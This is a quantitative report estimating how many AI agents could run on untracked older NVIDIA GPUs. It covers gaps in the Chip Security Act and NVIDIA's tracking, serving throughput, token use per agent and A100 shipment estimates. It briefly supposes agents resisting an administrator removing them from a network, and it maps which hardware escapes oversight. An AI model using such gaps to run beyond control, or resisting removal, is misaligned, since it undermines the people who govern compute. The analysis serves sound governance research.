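# Estimating how many AI agents an untracked fleet of older GPUs could run at once

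## The question, the chips and how a language model is served

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act. It reads a task, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and continues for many steps without a person prompting each one. Most agents run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel chips that data centres use for AI. NVIDIA, the largest designer of these chips, sold them for years before any government proposed to register them or verify their location. The legacy fleet consists of the A100, A800, V100 and older data-centre GPUs already sold, wherever they are now. The question is how many agents that fleet could run at once if whoever controls the chips used them for that purpose.

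The question matters because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that serves a model from its own data centre can monitor traffic and close accounts, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's server. That leaves the hardware as a point of control, but the hardware rules now being developed mostly cover chips that have not yet shipped.

### What the tracking rules reach

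In the United States the main proposal is the Chip Security Act. The version that the House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved in March 2026 would require exporters to build security mechanisms into the AI chip supply chain, possibly including on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

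The duty in the Act applies only when a chip changes hands or crosses a border. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would oblige the Secretary of Commerce to require a security mechanism for any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. An A100 that has sat in the same rack in Singapore since 2022 would not need one, and a separate clause exempts chips inside the United States. For chips already abroad, the Secretary would gain only an optional power to verify who owns them and where they are, and to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. CBO expected the committee's version to add work for about ten full-time employees, who would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. A staff that small would struggle to trace years of old sales as well.

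NVIDIA's own tracking has a similar gap. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud firms that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A small program on each server sends readings to NVIDIA, and the customer can use them to show American auditors where its processors are. By NVIDIA's count, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). But NVIDIA supports it only on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which include the H100 (Hopper) but not the older A100 (Ampere) or V100 (Volta). The cryptographic check that a GPU is genuine and unaltered requires Blackwell or newer, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, so it isn't available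 on Hopper chips either.

An untracked chip is one whose current location and user are not recorded by any authority or registry. The definition includes the user because a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any cards, so a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Older chips are not necessarily untracked. Many A100s are in the data centres of well-known cloud companies that could account for every one.

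There appears to be no published estimate of how many agents the legacy fleet could run, so one has to be built from published figures. The closest work is *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI, which covers newer chips. It calculates that the NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with one large open model, depending on how much text each request contains. The same method works for older hardware, with different chip figures.

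### The chips

A GPU's memory has to hold the model. Its memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read that memory, and its rated speed is the number of additions and multiplications it can do per second. Rated speed depends on how many bits represent each number, because arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less precise. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits, while INT8 and INT4 are whole-number formats of 8 and 4 bits.

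| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Speed at 16 bits (FP16), trillion operations/s | Speed at 8 bits (INT8), trillion operations/s | Computes in FP8 or FP4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 or 32 GB | about 900 GB/s | about 125 | about 62 | Neither |
| A100 40 GB | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 312 | 624 | Neither |
| A100 80 GB | 80 GB | 1,935–2,039 GB/s | 312 | 624 | Neither |
| A800 | 40 or 80 GB | as A100 | 312 | 624 | Neither |
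| H100 (for comparison) | 80 GB | about 3,350 GB/s | about 990 | about 1,980 | FP8 only |

The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet (2021). The sheet also lists speeds twice as high, marked with an asterisk, that assume sparsity, a technique that saves work by turning some of a model's parameters into zeros. Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, explains in *A100* (2026) that the right figure for an ordinary model is half the starred one. According to NVIDIA, the A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the V100 at 16 bits and, with sparsity, 20 times as fast at INT8, which gives V100 speeds of 312 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 125 and 1,248 ÷ 20 ≈ 62. The remaining V100 figures and the A800 and H100 rows are the values in common use for those cards, and the H100 values are for its fastest version.

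The A800 is a version of the A100 that NVIDIA adapted for the Chinese market after the US export controls of 2022. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists both as Ampere parts. The two differ in the link between cards, which carries 400 GB/s on the A800 and 600 GB/s on the A100.

That link matters once a model is too big for one card. The A100 comes as an SXM module or a PCIe card. The SXM module shares boards with three, seven or fifteen others and exchanges data with them at the full 600 GB/s. The PCIe card plugs into an ordinary server, and a bridge can join these cards only in pairs. Data going to any other card travels over the server's general-purpose connection at 64 GB/s. Two owners with eight A100s each may therefore have machines that differ greatly in how fast their GPUs exchange data.

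Analysts often convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of an H100. An A100 counts as 624 ÷ 1,980, or about 0.32 H100-equivalents. This unit is convenient for counting chips, but it is a poor basis for estimating token output because it ignores memory. An 80 GB A100 has the same memory capacity as an H100 and about 60% of its memory bandwidth.

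The last column of the table also affects speed. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 1,248 trillion 4-bit integer (INT4) operations per second, but the chip has no FP8 or FP4 units. On chips of this age, serving software usually stores a model's parameters at 4 bits to save memory and expands them to 16 bits for the arithmetic. The safer rate for an estimate is therefore the A100's 16-bit rate of 312 trillion operations per second, even if the parameters are stored at fewer bits.

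The worked example uses a server with eight 80 GB SXM A100s, which together have 640 GB of memory, about 16 TB/s of memory bandwidth and about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In May 2026 the American cloud company CoreWeave still offered such a server for rent. It recommended the server for models of up to 40 billion parameters per card, or for one compressed copy of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, spread over all eight cards. CoreWeave's server connects to others through a single 100-gigabit network port, which carries 12.5 GB/s, about a fiftieth of the speed between cards inside the server. It therefore makes sense to treat each server as a unit that runs its own copy of the model.

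### How a server answers a request

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training, and the chip multiplies by them to produce each new token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide their parameters into blocks and use a small routing step to pick a few blocks for each token. The active parameters are the ones used for a given token.

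Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. All 1 trillion have to be in memory, which takes about 500 GB at 4 bits each. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 64 billion operations, plus the operations for attention, the step that brings in information from earlier text. Mixture-of-experts models like this one therefore suit old chips with plenty of memory and modest speed better than conventional models of the same total size.

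The server handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores, for each, the intermediate values that later tokens will need. These stored values are called the KV cache, for "keys and values", and they take up GPU memory until the server removes them. Epoch AI calculates that with Kimi K2.6 the cache takes up about 280 MB for a context of 8,000 tokens and about three times that for 25,000 tokens. In decode, the server writes the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before.

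In Epoch AI's model, each stage takes approximately as long as the slower of two jobs, doing the arithmetic or moving the data. In prefill, the chip loads the weights once and applies them to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. In decode, it rereads the weights and the session's KV cache for every step, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

Older chips are therefore further behind newer ones in prefill than in decode. Each GPU in a GB200 rack has about four times the memory bandwidth of an 80 GB A100, but its rated 4-bit speed is about 32 times the A100's 16-bit speed. Agents read far more than they write, so the A100 would be at a large disadvantage if the server had to prefill the whole context on every call. But most of an agent's context stays the same from one call to the next, so a server that has kept the KV cache only needs to prefill the new part. For a 25,000-token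 context with 80% in the cache, that is 5,000 tokens.

Reading 500 GB of weights to write one token for one user would be wasteful, so servers process many sessions together in a batch and read the weights once for all of them. In a mixture of experts, a very small batch needs only some of the blocks, but a batch of about 100 sessions or more needs nearly all of them. The chip can also prefill new requests with the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle.

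The speeds below illustrate the effect of batching. They are calculated from Epoch AI's equations for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. These are ideal values, and real servers fall well short of them.

| Sessions in the batch | Time to serve the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
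| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 380 |

Up to 869 sessions, adding sessions raises total throughput steeply while slowing each session somewhat. This is because all sessions share the fixed time needed to read the weights, and each adds only a little KV cache to read. Beyond 869, arithmetic is the limit, so total throughput stops growing and doubling the number of sessions halves the speed of each. Longer contexts lower this threshold, to about 130 sessions at 25,000 tokens.

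The number of agents a server can run therefore depends on how fast each one has to run. Epoch AI assumed that every user wants at least 35 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which a service feels acceptable to a person. Nobody is waiting for an unattended agent's output, so an operator could accept a much lower speed and run more agents.

### The estimate as one formula

The whole estimate is a chain of multiplications and divisions:

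Agents = (chips shipped × share usable ÷ chips per server) × tokens per second per server × load factor ÷ tokens per second per agent

The share usable is the fraction of shipped chips that still work, are untracked and are located where someone could pool them into servers. The load factor is the share of the day a server is busy with agent work. Tokens per second per agent is an average that includes the time an agent spends waiting. The two token rates must count the same thing. Here both count output tokens, and the server's rate already accounts for the work of reading the input.

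This example uses invented round numbers to illustrate the formula, not to estimate the real fleet. Suppose manufacturers shipped 80,000 chips and half are usable. At eight chips per server, that makes 5,000 servers. If each server generates 500 tokens per second, the fleet can generate at most 2.5 million tokens per second, and a load factor of 0.4 reduces that to 1 million. If an agent needs 10 tokens per second on average, the fleet can run 100,000 agents at once.

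If each of the five uncertain inputs is wrong by a factor of two (the eight chips per server are a fixed choice), the answer ranges from about 3,100 agents, if every error pushes it down, to 3.2 million, if every error pushes it up. Errors seldom all push the same way. If they are independent and a factor of two is the typical size of each, the typical combined error is a factor of about 4.7, which gives a range of roughly 21,000 to 470,000 agents. That range is still wide, and refining the best-known input would barely narrow it.

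Treating the server's speed and the agent's needs as independent is also a generous assumption, because both depend on the model and the length of the context. Epoch AI's worldwide total falls from 20 billion to 6 billion tokens per second when the input grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens per request. Applying a server speed measured on short requests to agents with long contexts would therefore overstate the number of agents about threefold, even if every other input were correct.

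Memory sets a separate ceiling that the formula leaves out:

Sessions per server ≤ (server memory − memory for the model) ÷ KV cache per session

In the invented case, each server runs 20 agents on average. If the model left 100 GB of GPU memory free and each session's cache took 10 GB, only 10 sessions would fit, and the fleet would hold 50,000 agents at once instead of 100,000. The number of agents a server can run depends on whichever limit is lower, its token output or its memory. Memory is more likely to be the limit when agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, since a waiting agent writes no tokens but its cache still takes up memory. An operator can free GPU memory by moving idle caches into the server's ordinary memory, of which CoreWeave's machine has 2,048 GB, but this adds a delay each time an agent resumes.

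## What counts as one agent and how many tokens it uses

The last divisor in the formula, tokens per second per agent, depends on what counts as one agent. "Number of agents" can mean three quantities, and the same fleet gives a very different total for each.

One way to count agents is by open sessions, meaning copies of the agent that each have a task and a context, whether or not they are generating text at that moment. This count is the number of separate jobs, online accounts or targets that could have an agent assigned to them at once. Memory usually limits it.

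Another count is the number of sessions the fleet can serve at a stated speed. If every session has to write at 10 tokens per second, the fleet's total token output limits how many sessions it can run. This is the number to use when agents must keep pace with something, such as a live conversation or an administrator who is trying to remove them from a network.

A worker-equivalent is the number of tokens an AI needs to do the work one person does in a day, counting only tasks the AI can do. Dividing the fleet's daily token output by this number gives the working days of labour the fleet could supply each day. This calculation doesn't give the number of copies running, because ten slow sessions can do the same work as one fast session.

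An agent's average token rate depends heavily on which hours are counted. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions that 43 developers had run with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The average session stayed open for 8.2 hours. The model wrote for 16 minutes of that and tools ran for about 24, and for most of the rest the agent was waiting for its user. The sessions produced 186.9 million output tokens in total. That is 1.5 tokens per second per agent over the whole time the sessions were open, 18.7 over the 2,783 hours in which agents were working on a request, and about 45 over the time in which the model was writing. Choosing the wrong rate could therefore put an estimate out by a factor of 30. An unattended agent has no user to wait for, so 18.7 suits the legacy fleet best.

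Sub-agents complicate the count further. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) published 393 coding sessions from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and in 44% of them the main agent launched at least one sub-agent with its own fresh context. The sessions included 1,697 sub-agents, and the median one lasted 2.27 minutes. Each sub-agent has its own KV cache, so it makes sense to count it as a separate session, but doing so raises the number of agents without changing the total number of tokens.

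### How an agent uses tokens

An agent works through many short model calls, with tool use in between. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, the average user request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) found that in the median Claude Code session, tool results triggered 20 times as many model calls as the user did.

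Each call normally sends the model the whole history, plus whatever the last tool returned, so total input grows with the square of the number of calls (*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, 2026). Suppose a session starts at 10,000 tokens and each call adds 1,800, about the average growth in Zhu and colleagues' data. The model receives 181,000 input tokens in total over 10 calls and 9.9 million over 100 calls, or 55 times as many.

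The KV cache removes most of that work. With a perfect cache, the server in this example would prefill only 26,000 new tokens over 10 calls and 188,000 over 100. Measured caches come fairly close. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. The rate was 97.5% on calls that followed a tool result and 84.4% on calls that followed a user's message, because people often took so long to reply that the server had already deleted the cache. *TokTier* (2026) gives a published rate of 94.2% for an autonomous coding agent. The 80% in the worked example is therefore cautious.

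Pauses for tool calls are mostly short. Quilici and colleagues measured a median gap of 3.84 seconds between one call and the next, with about a tenth of gaps longer than a minute. Averages are much higher than medians because a few calls are very slow. Zhu and colleagues found that 4% of tool calls ran for more than a minute, and those calls accounted for 85% of all tool time.

When a session pauses, the operator can either keep its cache in memory or recompute it later. In a model of this choice by Zhu and colleagues, a server that kept idle caches for up to five minutes would already have about 94% of the input it needed in cache, but idle caches would take up 1.9 times as much memory as active ones. Keeping them for up to an hour would raise the cached share to 98.6% and the memory ratio to about 5. The memory ratios include time spent waiting for people, so they would be lower for unattended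 agents.

### How long the context gets

The worked example uses Epoch AI's figure of 25,000 tokens per call. Epoch AI took it from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, which each found that agentic coding requests averaged around 25,000 input tokens. Epoch AI added a case of 128,000 tokens because coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand.

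Newer measurements are closer to the longer case. The median call in Zhu and colleagues' data had about 119,000 cached input tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. In Quilici and colleagues' data, the median call had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Both datasets over-represent heavy users of recent commercial models, some of which accept a million tokens of context. Zhu and colleagues used data from their own daily work and warn that their results may not generalise to other organisations.

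Agents that do other work may have shorter contexts. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) describes research agents whose median context was 9,764 tokens on the first call, 41,045 by the eleventh and 68,118 by the thirtieth, but the median session had only 13 calls. In 91% of sessions with more than one call, the context shrank at least once, and the median reduction left less than a quarter of the previous context. The telemetry doesn't show why, but summarising or cutting old material would have that effect.

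An operator with limited memory could do the same on purpose and hold contexts near 25,000 tokens. How much worse the agents would then perform is unknown, and none of these traces measure it. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, the KV cache takes about 4.2 GB for 120,000 tokens, compared with about 0.9 GB for 25,000. Epoch AI also calculates that lengthening requests from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the output of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips to a twelfth. That overstates the loss for agents, because Epoch AI treated each request as a single turn with no earlier cache to reuse. But even when agents reuse their cache, a longer one slows decode.

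### Why input, cached input and output need separate counts

New input uses mainly arithmetic, output uses mainly memory bandwidth, and cached input uses memory and some bandwidth. A total that adds the three together therefore says little about how much hardware the work needs, and their proportions vary widely:

| Source | Cached input per output token | New input per output token | All input per output token |
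|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Zhu and colleagues, coding agents | 281 | 12.5 | 294 |
| *Workerville* (2026), multi-agent simulation, six models | Not reported | Not reported | 20 to 47 |

The worked example is closer to real coding agents than these ratios suggest. It has 5,000 new input tokens per call, and the average in Zhu and colleagues' data is about 6,600. The main differences are in cached context, where the example has 20,000 tokens and the data average 147,000, and in output, where the example has 1,000 tokens and the data average about 520. The example therefore understates the memory and bandwidth that a long coding session needs. The *Workerville* agents, by contrast, had about the same ratio of input to output as the example.

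The average price per token depends heavily on the mix of cached input, new input and output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.7* puts the model's average price at $3.85 per million tokens, assuming seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. With the mix that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the same list prices average about $0.77. A token count estimated from spending would therefore be about five times as high with the second mix as with the first.

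### Published estimates of tokens per day

Four published figures for the output tokens that go with one person's day range from 240,000 to 25 million.

The lowest figure, roughly 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, comes from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy (its central answer was 7 million). Epoch AI took human thinking speed to be 380 words per minute, which is about 182,000 words in eight hours. The figure assumes that one token from a model does as much as one token of human thought. Epoch AI doubted this, noting that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would imply.

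For that reason, Epoch AI made a second calculation using tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day would need 800,000 to 8 million. This is the most direct measure of a worker-equivalent, because it compares the model and the person on the same task. It also suits the worked example fairly well, because Kimi K2.6 is about level with GPT-5 as of August 2025 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, though the two models may need different numbers of tokens.

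The other two figures, which Epoch AI derived in May 2026, measure consumption. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion input and output tokens in one month, or about 23.5 million per employee per day. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, this comes to about 0.9 million output tokens, which Epoch AI rounded to 1 million. With the 294 input tokens per output token that Zhu and colleagues found, it would be only about 80,000.

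The highest figure is based on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Assuming 25 input tokens per output token, with 80% of the input cached, a million output tokens and their input cost $60 at Claude Opus 4.7's prices, so $300 buys 5 million output tokens. At Kimi K2.6's prices, they cost about $12, so $300 buys about 25 million.

The hundredfold gap between 240,000 and 25 million tokens comes from differences in pricing and in what is being measured, not from experts disagreeing about one quantity. Pricing the Apple allowance at Kimi K2.6's rates rather than Opus's accounts for a factor of five. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from comparing a person's thoughts with an engineer's spending limit. That limit is a maximum, and the engineer may run several agents at once while also working. Meta's average, by contrast, includes employees who hardly use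 AI. Neither company's figure measures how many tokens it takes to replace a day of someone's work, so the METR range of 800,000 to 8 million is the better basis for worker-equivalents.

That range still leaves out some uncertainty. METR's tasks are mainly software tasks, and an operator who needs two attempts to get one usable result needs twice the tokens. Token use also varies between runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs of one prompt differed by a factor of 30, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive coding problems also varied most between runs. These differences would largely average out across a large fleet, but the estimate then has to use the mean, which a few very long runs pull far above the median. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the mean session cost $9.70 at list prices and the median session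 cost $0.61.

In their data, the average agent spent each hour of work on requests writing about 67,000 tokens, reading 840,000 new input tokens and rereading 19 million from the cache. A session that kept up this pace 24 hours a day would write 1.6 million tokens daily, or 0.2 to 2 worker-equivalents by the METR range.

### How much speed an agent needs

Epoch AI's floor of 35 tokens per second comes from spot checks of commercial services, which ranged from about 30 to 60. Coding agents receive close to that in practice. Zhu and colleagues measured a median of 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, including the wait before the first token. But Quilici and colleagues write that the highest-throughput settings, though too slow for users to accept, still have practical uses for batch processing and very long-running agents.

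For an unattended agent, 5 to 10 tokens per second is a reasonable assumption, though not a measured requirement. Each call in the worked example writes 1,000 tokens, and the average wait for tools in Zhu and colleagues' data is about 17 seconds per call. Excluding prefill, a call takes 45 seconds at 35 tokens per second, 117 seconds at 10, and 217 seconds at 5. A typical request of about nine calls would take around 7 minutes at 35 tokens per second and just over half an hour at 5. Writing at a seventh of the speed makes the agent only about five times slower, because the wait for tools stays the same.

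Serving each agent more slowly lets the fleet run more agents at once, but it mostly divides the same output among them. Larger batches raise total throughput somewhat, but the number of worker-equivalents rises only in proportion to that gain. Slow agents are also poorly suited to work with deadlines, such as a phone call or a login that expires after a minute.

The table converts each figure into an average rate of output tokens, the divisor in the formula. For daily figures, the rate is the total divided by 86,400 seconds, because a fleet can run all night. The last column applies each rate to the invented fleet described earlier, which generates 1 million output tokens per second after the load factor.

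| What counts as one agent | Average output tokens per second | Agents on 1 million tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Open coding session, including waits for its user (Zhu and colleagues) | 1.5 | 670,000 |
| Coding session while working on a request (Zhu and colleagues) | 18.7 | 53,000 |
| Worked example, writing at 35 tokens per second | 22 | 45,000 |
| Worked example, writing at 10 tokens per second | 8.6 | 120,000 |
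| Worked example, writing at 5 tokens per second | 4.6 | 220,000 |
| Worker-equivalent at human thinking speed, 240,000 tokens a day | 2.8 | 360,000 |
| Worker-equivalent from METR tasks, 800,000 tokens a day | 9.3 | 110,000 |
| Worker-equivalent from METR tasks, 8 million tokens a day | 93 | 11,000 |
| Average use per Meta employee, 1 million tokens a day | 11.6 | 86,000 |
| Apple allowance at Kimi K2.6 prices, 25 million tokens a day | 289 | 3,500 |

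The last column assumes the same fleet output in every row, which favours the rows based on long contexts. In the first row, the fleet might run out of memory long before it reached 670,000 sessions.

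## How many A100-class and older chips were shipped

The first input in the formula is the number of chips shipped. NVIDIA does not publish unit sales for each chip, so any figure has to be estimated from its revenue. Epoch AI has made two such estimates, which differ by about a factor of two for 2022 and 2023. This report uses a central estimate of 1.8 million A100s and A800s, with a range from 1.4 million to 2.9 million.

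### From revenue to units

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments (the "sales series" below), covers NVIDIA chips from early 2022 onwards. Epoch AI starts with NVIDIA's reported quarterly data-centre revenue, then subtracts networking revenue and a further 1–5% for software and cloud services to estimate revenue from compute hardware. NVIDIA did not report networking separately for 2022, so Epoch AI assumed that compute made up 75% of data-centre revenue that year.

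The next step is to divide the hardware revenue among chips, mostly using NVIDIA's quarterly statements to investors. The A100 brought in most of the revenue until late 2022. By January 2023 the H100 was earning much more than the A100, and by September 2023 A100 revenue was shrinking. The evidence for the A800 is thinner because Epoch AI had only a combined share of about 20% for the A800 and the H800, the Chinese-market version of the H100.

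Dividing each chip's revenue by its average price then gives the number of units. Press and analyst reports put a single A100 at about $10,000 in 2023, and the *Financial Times* gave the same price for the A800. NVIDIA's eight-GPU A100 server launched at $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU, but that price covers the whole machine and excludes bulk discounts. Epoch AI used a range of $10,000 to $15,000, which has a geometric mean of about $12,250.

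The steps can be retraced roughly for NVIDIA's fiscal year 2023, which ran from February 2022 to January 2023:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | $15.0 billion |
| Compute revenue, at 75% | $11.3 billion |
| Hardware only, after removing about 3% | $11.0 billion |
| Less about 57,000 H100s at $29,600 | −$1.7 billion |
| Less about 38,000 A800s at $12,250 | −$0.5 billion |
| Left for A100s | $8.8 billion |
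| Divided by $12,250 | about 720,000 A100s |

The H100 and A800 rows use Epoch AI's unit estimates, so the table illustrates the method but does not test it. The count depends heavily on the assumed price. The same $8.8 billion would buy 880,000 A100s at $10,000 each or 590,000 at $15,000. Raising the compute share from 75% to 80% would add only about 8% to the count.

The best test of the method comes from newer chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are 8% too high and 15% too low. Epoch AI cites no such total for the A100 and has less evidence for A100 prices than for H100 prices. But errors of 8% and 15% are small compared with the spread in A100 prices, which suggests that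 the price range covers most of the uncertainty.

### Adding up the quarters

Epoch AI publishes the results by calendar quarter, with a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each.

| Quarter | A100s, median | A100s, 5th to 95th percentile | A800s, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 (from 31 January) | 148,000 | 113,000–191,000 | – |
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 173,000–294,000 | – |
| Q3 2022 | 215,000 | 166,000–279,000 | – |
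| Q4 2022 | 113,000 | 87,000–147,000 | 28,000 |
| Q1 2023 | 59,000 | 45,000–76,000 | 29,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 64,000 | 50,000–84,000 | 26,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 55,000 | 42,000–72,000 | 28,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 15,000 | 12,000–20,000 | 9,000 |
| Sum of unrounded figures | 896,000 | 688,000–1,164,000 | 121,000 |

Shipments of the two chips total about 1.02 million. Nearly 80% of the A100s shipped in 2022, before the H100 displaced them, and Epoch AI counts none after 2023.

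The range in the bottom row is wider than the total's true 5th-to-95th-percentile range, because adding up quarterly percentiles is exact only if the quarters' errors are perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent, high quarters would partly cancel low ones, and the range for A100s would shrink to roughly 800,000–1,000,000. The correct range is probably closer to the wide one, because the same price range applies to all eight quarters. If the average A100 really sold for $10,000, for example, every quarter's count is too low. The sums therefore give a slightly cautious range of 0.78–1.32 million for both chips.

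Epoch AI's figures count all chips delivered, including any that have since failed or been retired, so they fit the "chips shipped" term in the formula. They also don't separate 40 GB cards from 80 GB ones, which matters because eight 40 GB cards have only 320 GB of memory in total, too little for a 500 GB model.

### The earlier series, with twice as many chips

Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of NVIDIA data-centre chips in operation from 2017 to the end of 2024. Its estimate for Ampere chips, the A100's generation, was 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the end of 2024. Dividing by the A100's 312 trillion operations per second gives 2.6 million A100-equivalents.

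Epoch AI started from a list of known AI data centres. For each period, it multiplied the number of GPUs that came online by their estimated price. The resulting spending was only about a fifth of the total implied by NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, so Epoch AI scaled its figures up, assuming that the missing data centres bought the same mix of chips as the known ones. It also assumed that a chip starts work three months after its sale.

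The count depends on which of the A100's rated speeds the series uses. According to the documentation, it uses dense 16-bit speed on tensor cores, the units built for AI arithmetic. Epoch AI's hardware dataset lists that speed as 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the A100, which matches the 312 trillion. If the series used the 8-bit speed of 624 trillion instead, the same total would be only 1.3 million chips, and most of the disagreement with the sales series would disappear.

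The Hopper chips provide another check. The capacity series has 3.0 × 10²¹ operations per second of them at the end of 2024, which is 3.0 million cards at the H100's 16-bit speed but only 1.5 million at its 8-bit speed. The sales series has about 3.0 million H100s, H200s and H800s sold by the end of September 2024, three months earlier. Errors in price and chip mix could have cancelled out to produce the close match, but a mistake about precision is very unlikely.

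The capacity and sales series do disagree about Ampere chips. In the capacity series, Ampere capacity grew by 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, equal to 2.1 million A100s. The sales series has 1.02 million A100s and A800s for almost the same period. The gap is easiest to explain for fiscal 2023, the year retraced above. Allowing for the three-month delay, the capacity series adds 1.7 million A100-equivalents that year, about 2.2 times the roughly 760,000 A100s and A800s in the sales series.

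Most of the difference comes from the assumed price. The capacity series assumes a release price of $15,000 in May 2020 that falls 30% a year, so an A100 costs $7,350 by May 2022. Dividing the same revenue by $7,350 instead of $12,250 gives 1.67 times as many chips.

The rest of the gap, a further factor of 1.3, comes from how much revenue each series assigns to the A100. The capacity series counts 80% of the year's data-centre revenue, or $12.0 billion, as chip sales and assigns nearly all of it to Ampere. The sales series starts from a 75% share, removes software and cloud services, and assigns more of the remainder to early H100s, leaving about $9.3 billion for the A100 and A800.

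The cheaper Ampere data-centre cards NVIDIA sold in these years, such as the A10 and A40, explain little of the difference between the two series. Neither series counts them separately, so both treat money spent on them as money spent on flagship chips. As a result, both overstate the number of A100s and understate the total number of NVIDIA cards.

Most of the data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2022 can't have been A100s, which cost $10,000 or more, so many were probably cheaper cards. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* (2024) reports an estimate by the analyst firm TechInsights that NVIDIA shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, 42% more than the year before. That implies about 2.65 million in 2022. Revenue from these GPUs in 2022 was $10.9 billion, by the figures in eTeknix's *Nvidia Ships Nearly 4 Million Data-Center GPUs in 2023*, or about $4,100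 each.

If the cheaper cards sold for $2,000 on average (an illustrative guess), the remaining revenue would account for only about 550,000 flagship GPUs at $12,250 each. The sales series has 770,000 for that year, including H100s. The TechInsights figures are therefore weak evidence that even the sales series is somewhat high, and they don't support the capacity series' much larger number.

### Which figure to use

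For chips sold from February 2022 onwards, the sales series is the better source because its A100 price rests on reports from the time. The capacity series assumes that prices fall 30% a year, which would put an A100 at about $5,100 in May 2023, half of what buyers were reportedly paying. Epoch AI chose that rate because A100s and H100s appeared to sell for about half their original price after two years, evidence it described as anecdotal. The series was mainly meant to measure how fast total computing power was growing, and Epoch AI found that any yearly price cut between 10% and 40% gave nearly the same growth rate, but a count of one old generation is much more sensitive to the price.

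The capacity series is still needed for chips sold earlier, because the sales series has no NVIDIA data before 2022. It shows 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second of Ampere chips at the end of 2021, or about 0.7 million A100-equivalents. Two corrections pull this figure in opposite directions:

- **Timing.** The series dates a chip from when it starts work. To cover everything sold before February 2022, the right reading is the one for the first quarter of 2022, which is about 1.0 million.
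- **Price.** The price in the series had fallen from about $12,500 in late 2020 to about $8,000 by early 2022. Recalculating each quarter at $12,250 brings 1.0 million down to about 0.8 million.

The central estimate uses 0.8 million for these earlier sales. The table puts the two periods together.

| A100s and A800s shipped | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2022 | 0.6 million | 0.8 million | 1.0 million |
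| February 2022 to December 2023 | 0.8 million | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
| Total | 1.4 million | 1.8 million | 2.9 million |

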